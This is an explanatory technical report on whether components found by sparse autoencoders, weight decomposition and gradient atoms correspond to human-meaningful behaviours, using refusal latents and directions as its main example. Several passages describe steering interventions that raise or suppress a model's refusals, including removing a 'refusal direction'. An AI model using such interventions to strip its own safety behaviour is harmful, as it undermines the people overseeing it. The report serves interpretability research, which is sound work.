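# How to tell whether components found by unsupervised interpretability match human-meaningful behaviours

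## What the methods find and what a label claims

Interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. This report concerns language models, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a probability for every possible next token. That computation involves millions or billions of numbers that nobody set by hand, and most of them mean little on their own. Unsupervised interpretability methods break these numbers into many simpler components without a list of things to look for. People or language models then inspect the components and attach labels such as "Golden Gate Bridge", "arithmetic" or "refusal".

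A one- or two-word label for a component usually implies several separate claims about the network, and evidence for one claim may not test the others.

### Activations, weights and gradients

As a language model processes text, each layer produces an activation vector for each token, which is a list of numbers, often several hundred or several thousand long. The weights are the numbers that training sets. Most are in matrices, and a layer multiplies an activation vector by them to compute the next one. A gradient, computed during training, measures how a small change to each weight would alter the model's error on one document. It has one entry per weight, so gradients and weights share one very large parameter space, while activation vectors occupy a separate, much smaller space.

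A list of D numbers is also a point in D dimensions, so each of these spaces has directions. A search for meaning in activation space has to consider all directions, not only the individual neurons, which are the axes along which the computer happens to store the numbers. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of how this can happen. Suppose a layer has two neurons and each tracks one property. Rotating the directions for the two properties by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both properties, although the directions are still perpendicular and no information is lost.

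The linear representation hypothesis holds that an activation vector is approximately a weighted sum of meaningful directions, h(x) ≈ Σⱼ ρⱼ(x) wⱼ, where ρⱼ(x) measures how far the input x has some property j and wⱼ is the direction for that property. These properties, which the model supposedly represents or computes, are called features. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), the activation vector for the Matterhorn might have large components along the directions for "tallness", "symmetry", "pyramid" and "peak" at once. Part of the evidence for the hypothesis is that the vector for "men" minus the vector for "women" roughly equals the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen", as *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) recounts. There is also theoretical support from Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), who showed in *On the Origins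 of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* that next-token training by gradient descent favours linear representations in a simplified model of language, and who confirmed some of the theory's predictions on LLaMA-2. The hypothesis can be tested for a behaviour because it predicts that the length of the activation's projection onto a single direction should rise or fall steadily with the presence of the behaviour, as *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) explains.

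The superposition hypothesis, a companion idea, is that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by giving them directions that overlap a little. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which two features, each either on or off, share one number, h = f₁ − f₂. A positive value means the first is on, a negative value means the second is on, and the code fails only when both are on. If each is independently on one time in a hundred, that happens once in ten thousand inputs. But a purely linear readout can recover only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. Reading the features back properly requires both a nonlinear step and sparsity, meaning that few features are on at a time.

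The word "linear" covers more than one claim. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) distinguish between a direction added to an activation, a direction along which an activation is measured, and the weighted sum above. A computer stores both kinds of direction as lists of numbers, but they transform differently when the model is rewritten using other internal axes. Their example is earlier work on refusal by Arditi and colleagues, who estimated one vector and used it in two ways. They added it to activations, where its length matters, and they removed the activations' component along it, where only its orientation matters. Both interventions worked, and both served as evidence for a single "refusal direction".

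### Three ways to cut a network into components

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each unit of the SAE, or latent, has an encoder vector eᵢ and a bias bᵢ, which determine how active it is, and a decoder vector dᵢ, which is the direction it contributes. In the form that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, an activation vector x gives

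fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)  and  x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, b is a constant vector and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the sizes of the active latents' contributions and multiplies the sum by λ. Without the factor ‖dᵢ‖, the SAE could lower the penalty while keeping the same reconstruction, by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder vectors to match. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the most active latents.

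Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Anthropic's production model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The loss does not measure whether latents are meaningful. It is an assumption that sparse and accurate reconstructions will recover the model's own features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports synthetic cases with known features where the reconstruction looks good but most of the features are not recovered.

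SAEs decompose the activations that pass through a network. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) instead decomposes the weights, which perform the computation, by writing each matrix as an approximate sum of rank-one pieces, W ≈ Σᵢ uᵢvᵢᵀ. Each piece, called a parameter subcomponent, takes the dot product of the incoming activation with vᵢ and outputs uᵢ scaled by the result. Training favours a decomposition in which only a few subcomponents are needed on any input and the others can be removed, wholly or partly and in any combination, without affecting the output. In a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, the method left about 10,000 subcomponents in use, of which an average of 205 were needed at each token position. Calling a subcomponent "active" can mean either that it responds strongly to the incoming activation or that the final output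 depends on it. The first can be true without the second when later parts of the network suppress the subcomponent's effect.

The remaining method starts from training data. *Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) computed a gradient for each of 5,000 documents used to fine-tune Gemma-3 4B, a small open model, and after some rescaling approximated each gradient as a sparse sum, gᵢ ≈ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ dⱼ. Each direction dⱼ, called a gradient atom, is a change to the weights that a group of documents would jointly produce in training. The coefficients αᵢⱼ show how "active" each atom is on the training documents, not on the inputs that a finished model receives.

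In all three methods, one part of a component determines when it counts as active and another determines what it adds. These parts are the encoder and the decoder vector for an SAE latent, vᵢ and uᵢ for a subcomponent, and the coefficients and the direction for an atom. A single label covers both parts but may not fit both equally well.

### Topics and behaviours

The Golden Gate Bridge latent that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet activates in response to a topic. A behaviour is a way the model responds, such as declining a request, answering in a bulleted list or going back to correct an earlier step, and each of these can occur with almost any topic.

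A behavioural mode is meaningful to humans if people can recognise it, agree on when it occurs, and detect it from the model's outputs alone. Detection from outputs is important for testing because it provides a measure of the behaviour that doesn't depend on the component being tested. The detectors are often crude. Rosser counted a response as a bulleted list if at least two of its lines began with a bullet mark. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, counted a response as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot", which misses refusals phrased in unusual words.

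It is hard to agree on what a label means, even with a word as plain as "refusal". Two of Rosser's atoms have that label, and in the documents behind them, the instruction came without its material and the reply was "Please provide the input". This mode is real and easy to detect, but many readers would call it asking for clarification and would expect a refusal component to involve topics like bombs or stolen passwords.

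Topics and behaviours also tend to occur together, which makes them easy to confuse. A chat model mostly refuses harmful requests and accepts harmless ones, so on ordinary test data a component that tracks the harmfulness of the request will look just like one that tracks refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated the two using harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. In three open chat models, activations grouped mainly by harmfulness at the last token of the user's instruction, and mainly by refusal at the end of the formatting text that follows the instruction.

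An intervention supported the same conclusion. Zhao and colleagues took harmless instructions and appended a question about whether the request could cause harm, so the right answer was "No". Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to "Certainly", while pushing along the refusal direction left it at "No". The result shows that the two features differ inside these models, but both directions were built from labelled examples, and an unsupervised method might still return a component that mixes them.

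Templeton and colleagues likewise warn, when discussing their latents related to lying, that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. If a latent is active on stories about con artists, that supports at most a label for the topic of lying, not for the model's own lying.

### Four claims in one label

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 24,576 latents on activations from the sixth layer of Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. When they asked the model for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail, fewer than 100 latents were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. To find out which of these influence refusals, they clamped candidates, holding a latent's activation at a fixed high value while the model answered other prompts. Latent 22373 had the strongest and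 most consistent effect.

O'Brien and colleagues say only that this latent "mediates" refusal, meaning that intervening on it reliably changes the behaviour. Calling it "the refusal component" is a much stronger claim.

| Claim | What it asserts about latent 22373 | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | It is active when the model refuses | Many varied refusals, picked out by their outputs, and the share on which the latent is active |
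| Specificity | It is active only when the model refuses | A sample of everything that activates the latent, including weak activations, and the share that are refusals |
| Control | Changing it changes refusals and little else | Interventions that raise and lower it, with measurements of refusals and of unrelated abilities |
| Unit | It is the model's own part, not one of many equivalent cuts | A reason why the method could not equally well have returned other directions, and the latent's return in new training runs and other dictionary sizes |

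Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a finer scale of six levels, from a statistical trace in the activations to an account that predicts what the network will do in situations the account was not fitted to. They caution that one level does not necessarily imply the next, and the same is true of the four claims here.

**Sensitivity.** One refusal is weak evidence that latent 22373 is active in refusals generally. Dozens of latents were active during the Molotov refusal, including latent 216, which O'Brien and colleagues label "philosophy" because amplifying it makes the model bring up Western philosophy in answer to unrelated questions. A proper test would gather short and long refusals over weapons, privacy and medical advice, and count how often latent 22373 is active. Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity harder to measure rigorously at scale than specificity. It is easier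 to measure for behavioural modes, because an output detector can collect the positive cases without anyone looking inside the model.

**Specificity.** A latent can be active on every refusal and still be a poor sign of one. If 1% of a model's responses are refusals, and a latent is active on all of them and on 5% of everything else, only about 17% of the responses that activate it are refusals (0.01 out of 0.0595). Templeton and colleagues checked specificity by having Claude 3 Opus rate roughly 1,000 activations per latent against the proposed description. Strong activations fitted the description well, but weak ones fitted less well. The Golden Gate Bridge latent, for example, was also faintly active on other San Francisco landmarks. A list of a latent's strongest examples therefore makes its label look more accurate than it is. Latent 22373 can be tested with inputs that separate refusal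 from the things that usually accompany it, such as a harmful request that the model accepts, a story in which a bank clerk refuses a loan, or a question from the test set that O'Brien and colleagues used, "How can I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program. If the latent is active on harmful requests whether or not the model refuses them, "harmful request" is the better label.

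**Control.** The evidence on latent 22373 is richest here, and it is mixed. With the latent clamped at 12, refusals of unsafe prompts in the Wild Guard test set rose from 58% to 96%, but refusals of safe prompts also rose, from 6% to 68%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 69% to 36%, and O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the exam answers that would explain the fall. Clamping the latent therefore does change refusals, but the claim that it changes little else is false at this setting. Clamping the philosophy latent also reduced accuracy, in some cases by more, which suggests that the harm comes from this way of intervening rather than from anything specific to refusal. The label still lacks support, because an intervention that does this much damage cannot show what the latent does in normal operation.

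The experiment also moved the latent in only one direction. Rosser pushed one of the "refusal" atoms in both directions, and the behaviour fell from 50% of test responses to none but rose only to 55%. At the low end the model answered "Okay." to incomplete requests, and at the high end it became wordier, so Rosser suggests that the atom captures something like terseness versus verbosity. The drop to zero fits both "refusal" and "verbosity", and the second reading became apparent only from the other measurements.

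**Unit.** Even a latent that passed every test so far might be an artefact of how the method divides the network into components. For some methods, rotated versions of a solution meet the objective equally well, so the individual directions are arbitrary. Sparsity removes much of that freedom for SAEs, but the latents still depend on the chosen dictionary size. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) describes how a "scientist" latent in a small SAE splits into latents for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer in a larger one. The paper distinguishes the cut-offs that an analyst's tool imposes from those that the network acquired in training, and there is no general reason for the two to coincide. Bushnaq and colleagues add in a footnote that calling any component a network's true mechanism assumes that such mechanisms exist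 outside toy models.

O'Brien and colleagues found five latents that mediate refusal in Phi-3 Mini. The model may have a single refusal mechanism that an SAE of this size split into several latents, or it may have several mechanisms that share an English name. Clamping the latents one at a time cannot show which is true.

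## Which directions the mathematics can single out

Whether latent 22373 can count as a unit of the model depends partly on the SAE's objective, the quantity that training minimises. If two sets of directions reach the same value of the objective on the same data, the method gives no reason to prefer either, and a label on one of the directions describes something the training run found by chance.

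### Rotated solutions and rotated models

Rotation indeterminacy means that a method's objective does not uniquely determine the components. Suppose a method returns two perpendicular directions d₁ and d₂, and its objective depends only on the plane that contains them. Any other perpendicular pair in that plane then does equally well. An activation vector along d₁ usually has a nonzero component along both of the new directions, so the new pair is active on different inputs, and labels that fit d₁ and d₂ may not fit either new direction.

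We can instead rotate the model's coordinates. Let R be a rotation matrix, so that RᵀR = I, where I is the identity matrix. If we replace each activation vector h with Rh, and each weight matrix W that reads it with WRᵀ, the next layer receives WRᵀRh = Wh, and the model's outputs do not change. We can rotate an SAE to match by replacing its encoder and decoder vectors eᵢ and dᵢ with Reᵢ and Rdᵢ. Then (Reᵢ)·(Rx) = eᵢ·x, so each latent has the same activation on every token as before, and the evidence for its label is unchanged. The loss also stays the same, because rotations preserve length.

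The two cases differ in whether the components' activations on a fixed set of texts change. This matters when researchers compare components of two models. Separately trained models don't share internal axes, so the decoder vectors for the same feature can be nearly perpendicular. To make a fair comparison, researchers can use the latents' activations on the same texts or estimate R first. Two SAEs trained on the same model share its axes, so the angle between their decoder vectors is informative.

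Some rotations do change what the model computes. Inside a layer that applies ReLU to each number separately, ReLU(Rh) generally differs from R·ReLU(h). Only reordering and positive rescaling of the neurons can be applied before or after ReLU with the same result. The neurons are therefore special axes for the computation, although that doesn't make them meaningful to people. When an invertible matrix M stretches the axes, a direction d that the model adds becomes Md, while a direction e along which it measures becomes (M⁻¹)ᵀe. Yao and colleagues drew this distinction between added and measured directions. Dot products between the two kinds stay the same, but lengths and angles among the decoder vectors change. This changes the SAE's squared error, so training on the stretched activations may produce different latents.

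Even without rotation, most methods leave order, scale and sometimes sign open. The number 22373 is only a position in a list, and another run could put the same direction at position 51. Doubling a decoder vector and halving its activation leaves the contribution to the reconstruction unchanged, so the value of 12 at which O'Brien and colleagues clamped their latent has a meaning only together with the length of its decoder vector. Where activations may be negative, (−f)(−d) = fd, and the sign is arbitrary as well. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (2018) defines a decomposition of data into a dictionary D and coefficients B as essentially unique if every alternative D′, B′ satisfies

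D = D′ΠΣ  and  B = Σ⁻¹ΠᵀB′,

where Π reorders the directions and Σ rescales each one. A negative entry in Σ flips a sign.

### What variance can settle

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which data vary most. The components are the unit eigenvectors v of the data's covariance matrix C, so Cv = λv, and the eigenvalue λ is the variance along v. Unit length fixes their scale and decreasing variance fixes their order, but their sign is arbitrary because −v satisfies the same equation. If two components v₁ and v₂ have the same λ, every linear combination of them also satisfies the equation with that λ, since C(av₁ + bv₂) = λ(av₁ + bv₂). PCA then determines the plane they span but not the axes within it.

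The rest of the argument uses a small example. Let s₁ and s₂ be two independent sources, representing two features that are rarely on. Each equals +1 with probability 0.05, −1 with probability 0.05, and otherwise 0. Each has variance 0.1 and they are uncorrelated, so their covariance matrix is C = 0.1·I. Any rotation R leaves this covariance unchanged, because R(0.1·I)Rᵀ = 0.1·I. PCA run on samples of these sources will still return two definite directions, but sampling noise determines them.

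Nearly equal variances are almost as bad as equal ones. If two components have true variances λ₁ and λ₂, and sampling adds a spurious covariance ε between them, the leading component turns by ½·arctan(2ε/(λ₁ − λ₂)). With variances of 1.00 and 0.98, a spurious covariance of 0.01 turns it by 22.5 degrees.

Classical factor analysis cannot determine the directions of its factors from the covariance, whatever the variances are. It models each observation as x = Lf + noise, where the factors f are uncorrelated with variance 1 and the matrix L holds their loadings. The factors contribute LLᵀ to the covariance, and since (LR)(LR)ᵀ = LLᵀ for any rotation matrix R, rotating the factors leaves the covariance unchanged. Psychologists nevertheless rotated their factors, most often with Varimax, a 1958 procedure for finding axes on which a few loadings are large and the rest are close to zero. Textbooks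 recommended it to make the factors easier to interpret. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, argue that Varimax also estimates the actual factors.

Their argument relies on heavy tails, which raise the kurtosis κ, the average fourth power of a centred variable divided by the square of its variance. A Gaussian (bell-shaped) variable has kurtosis 3. Each source in the example has kurtosis 0.1/0.1² = 10, and after a 45-degree rotation each new coordinate has only 6.5. A procedure that seeks large fourth powers therefore finds the original axes, even though rotation leaves the covariance unchanged. The axes become harder to find as the tails get lighter. *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (Han, 2022) gives a sample size that suffices to recover the rotation and grows as 1/(κ − 3)² as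 κ approaches 3, though it is unclear whether so many samples are necessary.

### How sparsity picks the axes

The sparsity penalty of an SAE is closely related to the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. In the true axes of the example, the average L1 norm is E|s₁| + E|s₂| = 0.200. After a 45-degree rotation, the coordinates are (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2, and their absolute values add up to √2 times the larger of |s₁| and |s₂|. At least one source is on with probability 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so the average is 0.19·√2 ≈ 0.269. A rotation of only 10 degrees raises it to 0.228. The average rises because an input with one active source has an L1 norm of 1 in the true axes and a larger one in any other axes, where its activity is spread over two coordinates. The L1 norm can therefore identify the true axes, up to sign and order, which variance could not.

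The L1 norm cannot identify the source axes when the sources are Gaussian. The joint density of two independent Gaussians with equal variance depends only on s₁² + s₂², so rotating the data leaves their distribution unchanged. If each source has variance 0.1, the average L1 norm is about 0.505 for every choice of axes. No other objective would help, because it would also give the same result for every rotation.

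Minimising the L1 norm to find sparse components can also give the wrong axes. If each source is on with probability q, the average L1 norm is 2q in the true axes and √2·(2q − q²) after the 45-degree rotation. The two are equal at q = 2 − √2 ≈ 0.586. Above that, the rotated axes have the minimum norm, so the method returns a unique answer that mixes the two sources. When both sources are always on, the data sit on the four corners of a square, and the axes with the lowest L1 norm run along its diagonals.

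PCA depends on differences in variance between directions. Whitening, a common preparatory step, removes those differences by rescaling data to equal variance in every direction, using z = C^(−1/2)(x − μ), where μ is the mean and C is the covariance of x. The covariance of z is C^(−1/2) C C^(−1/2) = I, whose eigenvalues all equal 1, so PCA on whitened data has no preferred axes.

Independent component analysis (ICA) often starts from whitened data. It assumes that x = As, with independent sources s of variance 1 and an unknown square mixing matrix A, so the covariance of the centred data is C = AAᵀ. Whitening gives z = Qs with Q = C^(−1/2)A, and QQᵀ = C^(−1/2)AAᵀC^(−1/2) = I. Only a rotation (possibly with a reflection) remains unknown, and finding it requires information beyond the covariance, such as kurtosis. For a unit vector w, the kurtosis of w·s exceeds 3 by Σᵢ wᵢ⁴κᵢ, where κᵢ is the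 excess kurtosis of source i. If there are two sources with the same positive excess, this sum is largest only along the two source axes. If both are Gaussian, it is zero in every direction. A single Gaussian source can still be identified because the directions of the other sources determine its own, but if two sources are Gaussian, the data cannot single out any axes in the plane they span.

### When a sparse dictionary is unique

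ICA with a square matrix can find no more sources than there are dimensions. Superposition would put many more features than that into the activations, so the theory relevant to SAEs concerns dictionaries with more directions than dimensions. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, consider data y = Aa, where A has m columns and each code a has at most k nonzero entries. They assume the spark condition, which requires that two different codes with at most k nonzero entries never produce the same y, or equivalently that any 2k columns of A are linearly independent. Then, given enough varied samples, any dictionary of the same size that reproduces the data exactly with at most k nonzero entries per code must equal A, up to the order and scaling of its columns.

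The argument is simplest for k = 2. Inputs with features 1 and 2 active fill one plane, and inputs with features 1 and 3 active fill another. A rival dictionary has only finitely many pairs of directions, so if a plane contains enough samples, the rival must use the same pair for at least two linearly independent samples. That pair then spans the same plane, so the rival reproduces every plane that has enough samples. The two planes here intersect in the line of feature 1, so the rival must contain that line too.

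Hillar and Sommer's randomised version holds with k + 1 samples for each possible set of k active features. For a dictionary of 4,096 directions with 40 active at a time, a modest size for an SAE, that is about 10⁹⁸ samples. Far fewer may be enough, but no SAE's training data will ever reach that number.

*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) relaxes the theorem in two ways that matter for real data. It allows noise, and if the noise is small enough, the error in the recovered directions is at most proportional to it. It also doesn't require every set of active features to occur. In the simplest version of the condition, each feature belongs to the same number of the sets that do occur, and is the only feature common to all the sets that contain it. For example, if 100 features are arranged in a 10-by-10 grid and one row or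 one column is active at a time, only 20 sets occur, and each feature is the only one shared by its row and its column.

The theorem also covers a dictionary that is too large. If an analyst allows 110 directions in the grid example, at least 90 of the 100 originals are still among them. This again requires a very large number of samples, more than a hundred trillion for each row and column. There is also no known efficient way to check the assumptions in general, because deciding whether a matrix meets the spark condition is NP-hard. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) handles the case where the number of features is unknown, and identifies the smallest set that explains the data. It too needs an upper limit on how many features each data point contains.

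All these theorems assume that some procedure has found codes of the required sparsity. An SAE has to compute its codes with a simple encoder, and it always leaves some error. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore define identifiability by what a second training run would return. An SAE is nearly identifiable if independent runs on unlimited data give almost the same dictionary and almost the same activations, up to order and sign. They prove that this holds under four conditions:

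- The reconstruction error is low.
- Decoder vectors that are active together are nearly perpendicular. More exactly, (1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖² for a small δ and for all coefficients z on the latents that are active on either of two inputs.
- Active sets vary enough that no two latents always occur together.
- Within each active set, the strengths of the latents vary freely.

The difference between two runs shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does.

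Nelson and colleagues also prove that a fixed dictionary does not by itself determine the activations. For example, let d₁ and d₂ be perpendicular unit vectors and let d₃ = (d₁ + d₂)/√2. The activation vector d₁ + d₂ then has two exact codes, one with d₁ and d₂ each at strength 1, and one with only d₃ at strength √2. Suppose d₁, d₂ and d₃ are labelled "refusal", "weapons" and "refusing to discuss weapons". On the same refusal, one encoder could use the first code and another the second. A sensitivity test of the "refusal" latent would then give different results for the two encoders, even though the latent's direction is the same in both. An L1 penalty favours the code with only the compound latent, because its strengths sum to √2 rather than 2.

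*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reaches a related conclusion for a simplified SAE whose encoder and decoder share their weights. When the feature directions overlap in certain regular patterns, the true directions minimise the reconstruction loss, but the SAE's activations can still be wrong. In one example, three features share two dimensions, and the second and third point in opposite directions. True values of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 come out as 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the strongest feature looks weaker than the first and the third looks absent. No other method could do better without further information, because the SAE's input contains only the difference between the second and third values. The paper proves exact and unique recovery only in the limit where features are so rare that almost no input has two of them.

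### Why language-model activations may not qualify

Shi and colleagues point out that a positive theorem applies to a trained model only if the model meets the theorem's assumptions or another result covers the case where it doesn't. Several of the assumptions look doubtful for language models.

Reconstruction error is the easiest to check. The sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on Claude 3 Sonnet left up to about a third of the variance unexplained. Nelson and colleagues scaled the activations of Pythia-160M, a small open model, to length 1 and trained a standard SAE on them, and the mean squared error was still 0.166. Repeated runs did not produce the same dictionary.

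Varied co-occurrence is the most important condition for behaviours. If two features are always on together and in a fixed proportion, the data contain only sd₁ + sd₂ = s(d₁ + d₂), and a single latent along d₁ + d₂ is the sparsest possible description. In ordinary chat data, refusal and harmful requests come close to this. To keep them apart, a dictionary would need training data that include the kind of unusual prompts Zhao and colleagues used to separate the two, and no improvement to the objective can replace those prompts.

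Common SAE designs also make the near-perpendicular condition hard to meet. ReLU allows no negative activations, so an SAE that uses it needs a separate latent for each end of a two-sided property. Nelson and colleagues cite earlier findings that trained dictionaries often contain both a direction d and a near copy of −d. Such a pair is almost as far from perpendicular as two directions can be, and it uses two dictionary entries for one line. Allowing negative activations removes the duplication but makes the sign of each direction arbitrary.

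Even if the best solution is unique, training may not reach it. The usual encoder makes one linear pass and then discards small values, and Nelson and colleagues note that this may be too simple to compute the best sparse code even when the dictionary is right. They tried an encoder that refines the code over five steps. On artificial data, repeated runs with this encoder agreed almost perfectly. On Pythia-160M, it had the lowest error of all their variants but less agreement between runs than the others, and they conclude that optimisation is the main remaining barrier. The form of the sparsity constraint may also matter. Korznikov and colleagues found one design that recovered artificial features where others with similar loss functions failed. They attribute this to its hard limit on the number of active latents, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

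### Symmetric data and features without a single direction

A symmetry argument connects the cases so far. If rotating or reflecting all activations by some M leaves the data distribution unchanged, then applying M to all the vectors of any SAE gives another SAE with the same loss. This is because the new SAE has the same loss on the transformed data as the original had on the original data, and the two datasets have the same distribution. Each symmetry of the data therefore leaves an ambiguity in the solution, and there may be other ambiguities too. The distribution of the two sparse sources is symmetric only under quarter turns and certain reflections, which change only the sign and order of the components. Gaussian sources with equal variance are symmetric under every rotation, so any rotation of a solution is equally good.

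Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that symmetries in the inputs cause a further problem. If rotating an image changes a model's activations by a linear map, a feature such as "contains a triangle" has a different direction for each orientation. An SAE with one latent per feature then learns directions that match none of them. An SAE with a latent for every feature in every orientation has to fit many strongly overlapping directions, which increases interference. They instead assign each feature a single latent that ignores orientation, and learn the effect of the rotation as a separate matrix.

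Erdogan and Lucic tested this on artificial activations with 16 dimensions, between 8 and 32 known features, and a symmetry with four positions. The modified SAEs recovered the true directions better than ordinary SAEs as the number of features grew, although they reconstructed the activations less accurately. Erdogan and Lucic suspect that the ordinary SAEs reduced their error by using directions that help reconstruct unrelated inputs but match no feature. For images of simple shapes, the learned matrices explained more than 97% of the variance in the rotated activations, which supports the assumption of a linear map. Their experiments concern images, and it is an open question how much of language has such symmetries.

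A feature can also be inherently multidimensional. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) prove that if a model reads a feature through a linear map, the relevant information lies in a subspace that is the same in every context. This subspace is a single direction only under an additional condition. Arithmetic with remainders is a standard example of a larger subspace, because models can arrange the numbers in a circle so that addition becomes rotation. Saurez and colleagues trained small networks on division modulo 97, with a nonlinear final stage in place of the usual linear one. Some runs developed the circle and others reached about 95% accuracy without it, but a linear readout worked only for the runs with the circle. Rotating the axes in the plane of such a circle changes only which number sits at angle zero, so the label "remainder modulo 97" applies to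 the whole plane rather than to either axis.

### Weight matrices and their factors

Methods that decompose weights start from a given matrix W. The singular value decomposition writes any such matrix as W = Σᵢ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, where the input directions vᵢ are perpendicular to each other, as are the output directions uᵢ, and each singular value σᵢ ≥ 0 measures how strongly W amplifies vᵢ. As in PCA, if the singular values differ, the result is unique except that uᵢ and vᵢ can flip sign together. If several singular values are equal, the corresponding input and output directions can rotate jointly. The decomposition does not depend on which inputs the matrix receives.

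Without the demand for perpendicular directions, almost nothing is fixed, as a derivation of one line shows. Write W = UVᵀ, where column i of U and column i of V form the rank-one piece uᵢvᵢᵀ. For any invertible matrix M,

(UM)(V(M⁻¹)ᵀ)ᵀ = U M M⁻¹ Vᵀ = UVᵀ.

The same matrix can be written as a sum of different pieces. If e₁ and e₂ are the unit vectors along the two axes of a plane, the 2-by-2 identity matrix is e₁e₁ᵀ + e₂e₂ᵀ, and it is also e₁(e₁ − e₂)ᵀ + (e₁ + e₂)e₂ᵀ. We can't tell which pair of pieces is right by inspecting the matrix alone, or by requiring that the pieces add up to W, because both pairs meet that requirement.

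Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, start from this freedom, noting that even a neuron-by-neuron description of a network is perfectly accurate. They propose also requiring that as few pieces as possible be necessary on any one input, and preferring simple pieces. The number of necessary pieces depends on the data, so it can distinguish between equally accurate decompositions. In the example of two sparse sources, the identity matrix receives (s₁, s₂), and we count the pieces whose removal would change the output. The average per input is 0.200 for the pieces e₁e₁ᵀ and e₂e₂ᵀ. It is 0.285 for the skewed pair above, because when only s₂ is on, both pieces respond and one cancels part of the other. It is 0.370 for pieces along axes at 45 degrees. With Gaussian inputs, both pieces are almost always necessary in every version, so the count does not favour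 any of them.

The remaining ambiguity is mild. A piece does not change when u doubles and v halves, or when both flip sign, so only the product uvᵀ is determined. Support for the requirement comes from small networks whose mechanisms Braun and colleagues knew in advance. The requirement also shares a weakness with sparsity in activation space, because it gives no reason to separate two mechanisms that are always needed together in the data.

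Factorisations matter for gradients as well. A low-rank adapter is a common tool for fine-tuning. It leaves the original matrix W₀ alone and trains a correction BA, where B has only a few columns and A equally few rows. Let Gᵢ be the gradient of document i's loss with respect to the full matrix W₀ + BA. By the chain rule, the gradients for the two factors are GᵢAᵀ for B and BᵀGᵢ for A. Methods that group documents by their gradients compare these with an inner product, or with its normalised form, the cosine. Now re-factor the adapter as B′ = BM and A′ = M⁻¹A, which leaves the model's function untouched. The inner product between documents i and j becomes

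tr(GᵢAᵀ(MMᵀ)⁻¹AGⱼᵀ) + tr(GᵢᵀB(MMᵀ)BᵀGⱼ),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If M is orthogonal, meaning a rotation or reflection, MMᵀ = I and the expression is what it was before. All cosines between documents survive. Under any other M they generally do not.

The effect can be large. Suppose that two documents have identical gradients of length 1 for B, and perpendicular gradients of length 1 for A. The cosine between their combined gradients is 1/2. Doubling B and halving A halves the gradients for B and doubles those for A, so the cosine falls to 0.25/4.25 ≈ 0.06. Halving B and doubling A raises it to 4/4.25 ≈ 0.94. An analyst would treat the two documents as unrelated in the first case and as near duplicates in the second, although the model is the same. The full gradients Gᵢ do not depend on the factoring, so comparisons based on them avoid the problem but require much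 more computation.

### Unique directions without human meaning

The mathematics can completely determine a direction that corresponds to nothing a person would name. For example, two independent sources could again each have variance 0.1, but with directions w₁ and w₂ that are 60 degrees apart, as overlapping features might be. The covariance is 0.1(w₁w₁ᵀ + w₂w₂ᵀ), and its eigenvectors lie along w₁ + w₂ and w₁ − w₂, with variances of 0.15 and 0.05. Because these variances differ, PCA will return the same two directions on every run with enough data, and both of them mix the two features.

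Sparse methods can also have a unique optimum that doesn't match human-meaningful behaviours. The optimum depends on how often features occur together in the training text, so a frequent combination may get its own latent while a rare but important behaviour gets none. A different mixture of texts would give a different optimum, which might also be unique. Nelson and colleagues describe agreement between runs as a prerequisite for finding a model's true features, but their measurements suggest that it is far from sufficient. On Pythia-160M, allowing negative activations raised the overlap between the active latents of two runs from 0.40 to 0.63, but accuracy at picking out concepts chosen by people barely changed, from 0.909 to 0.906.

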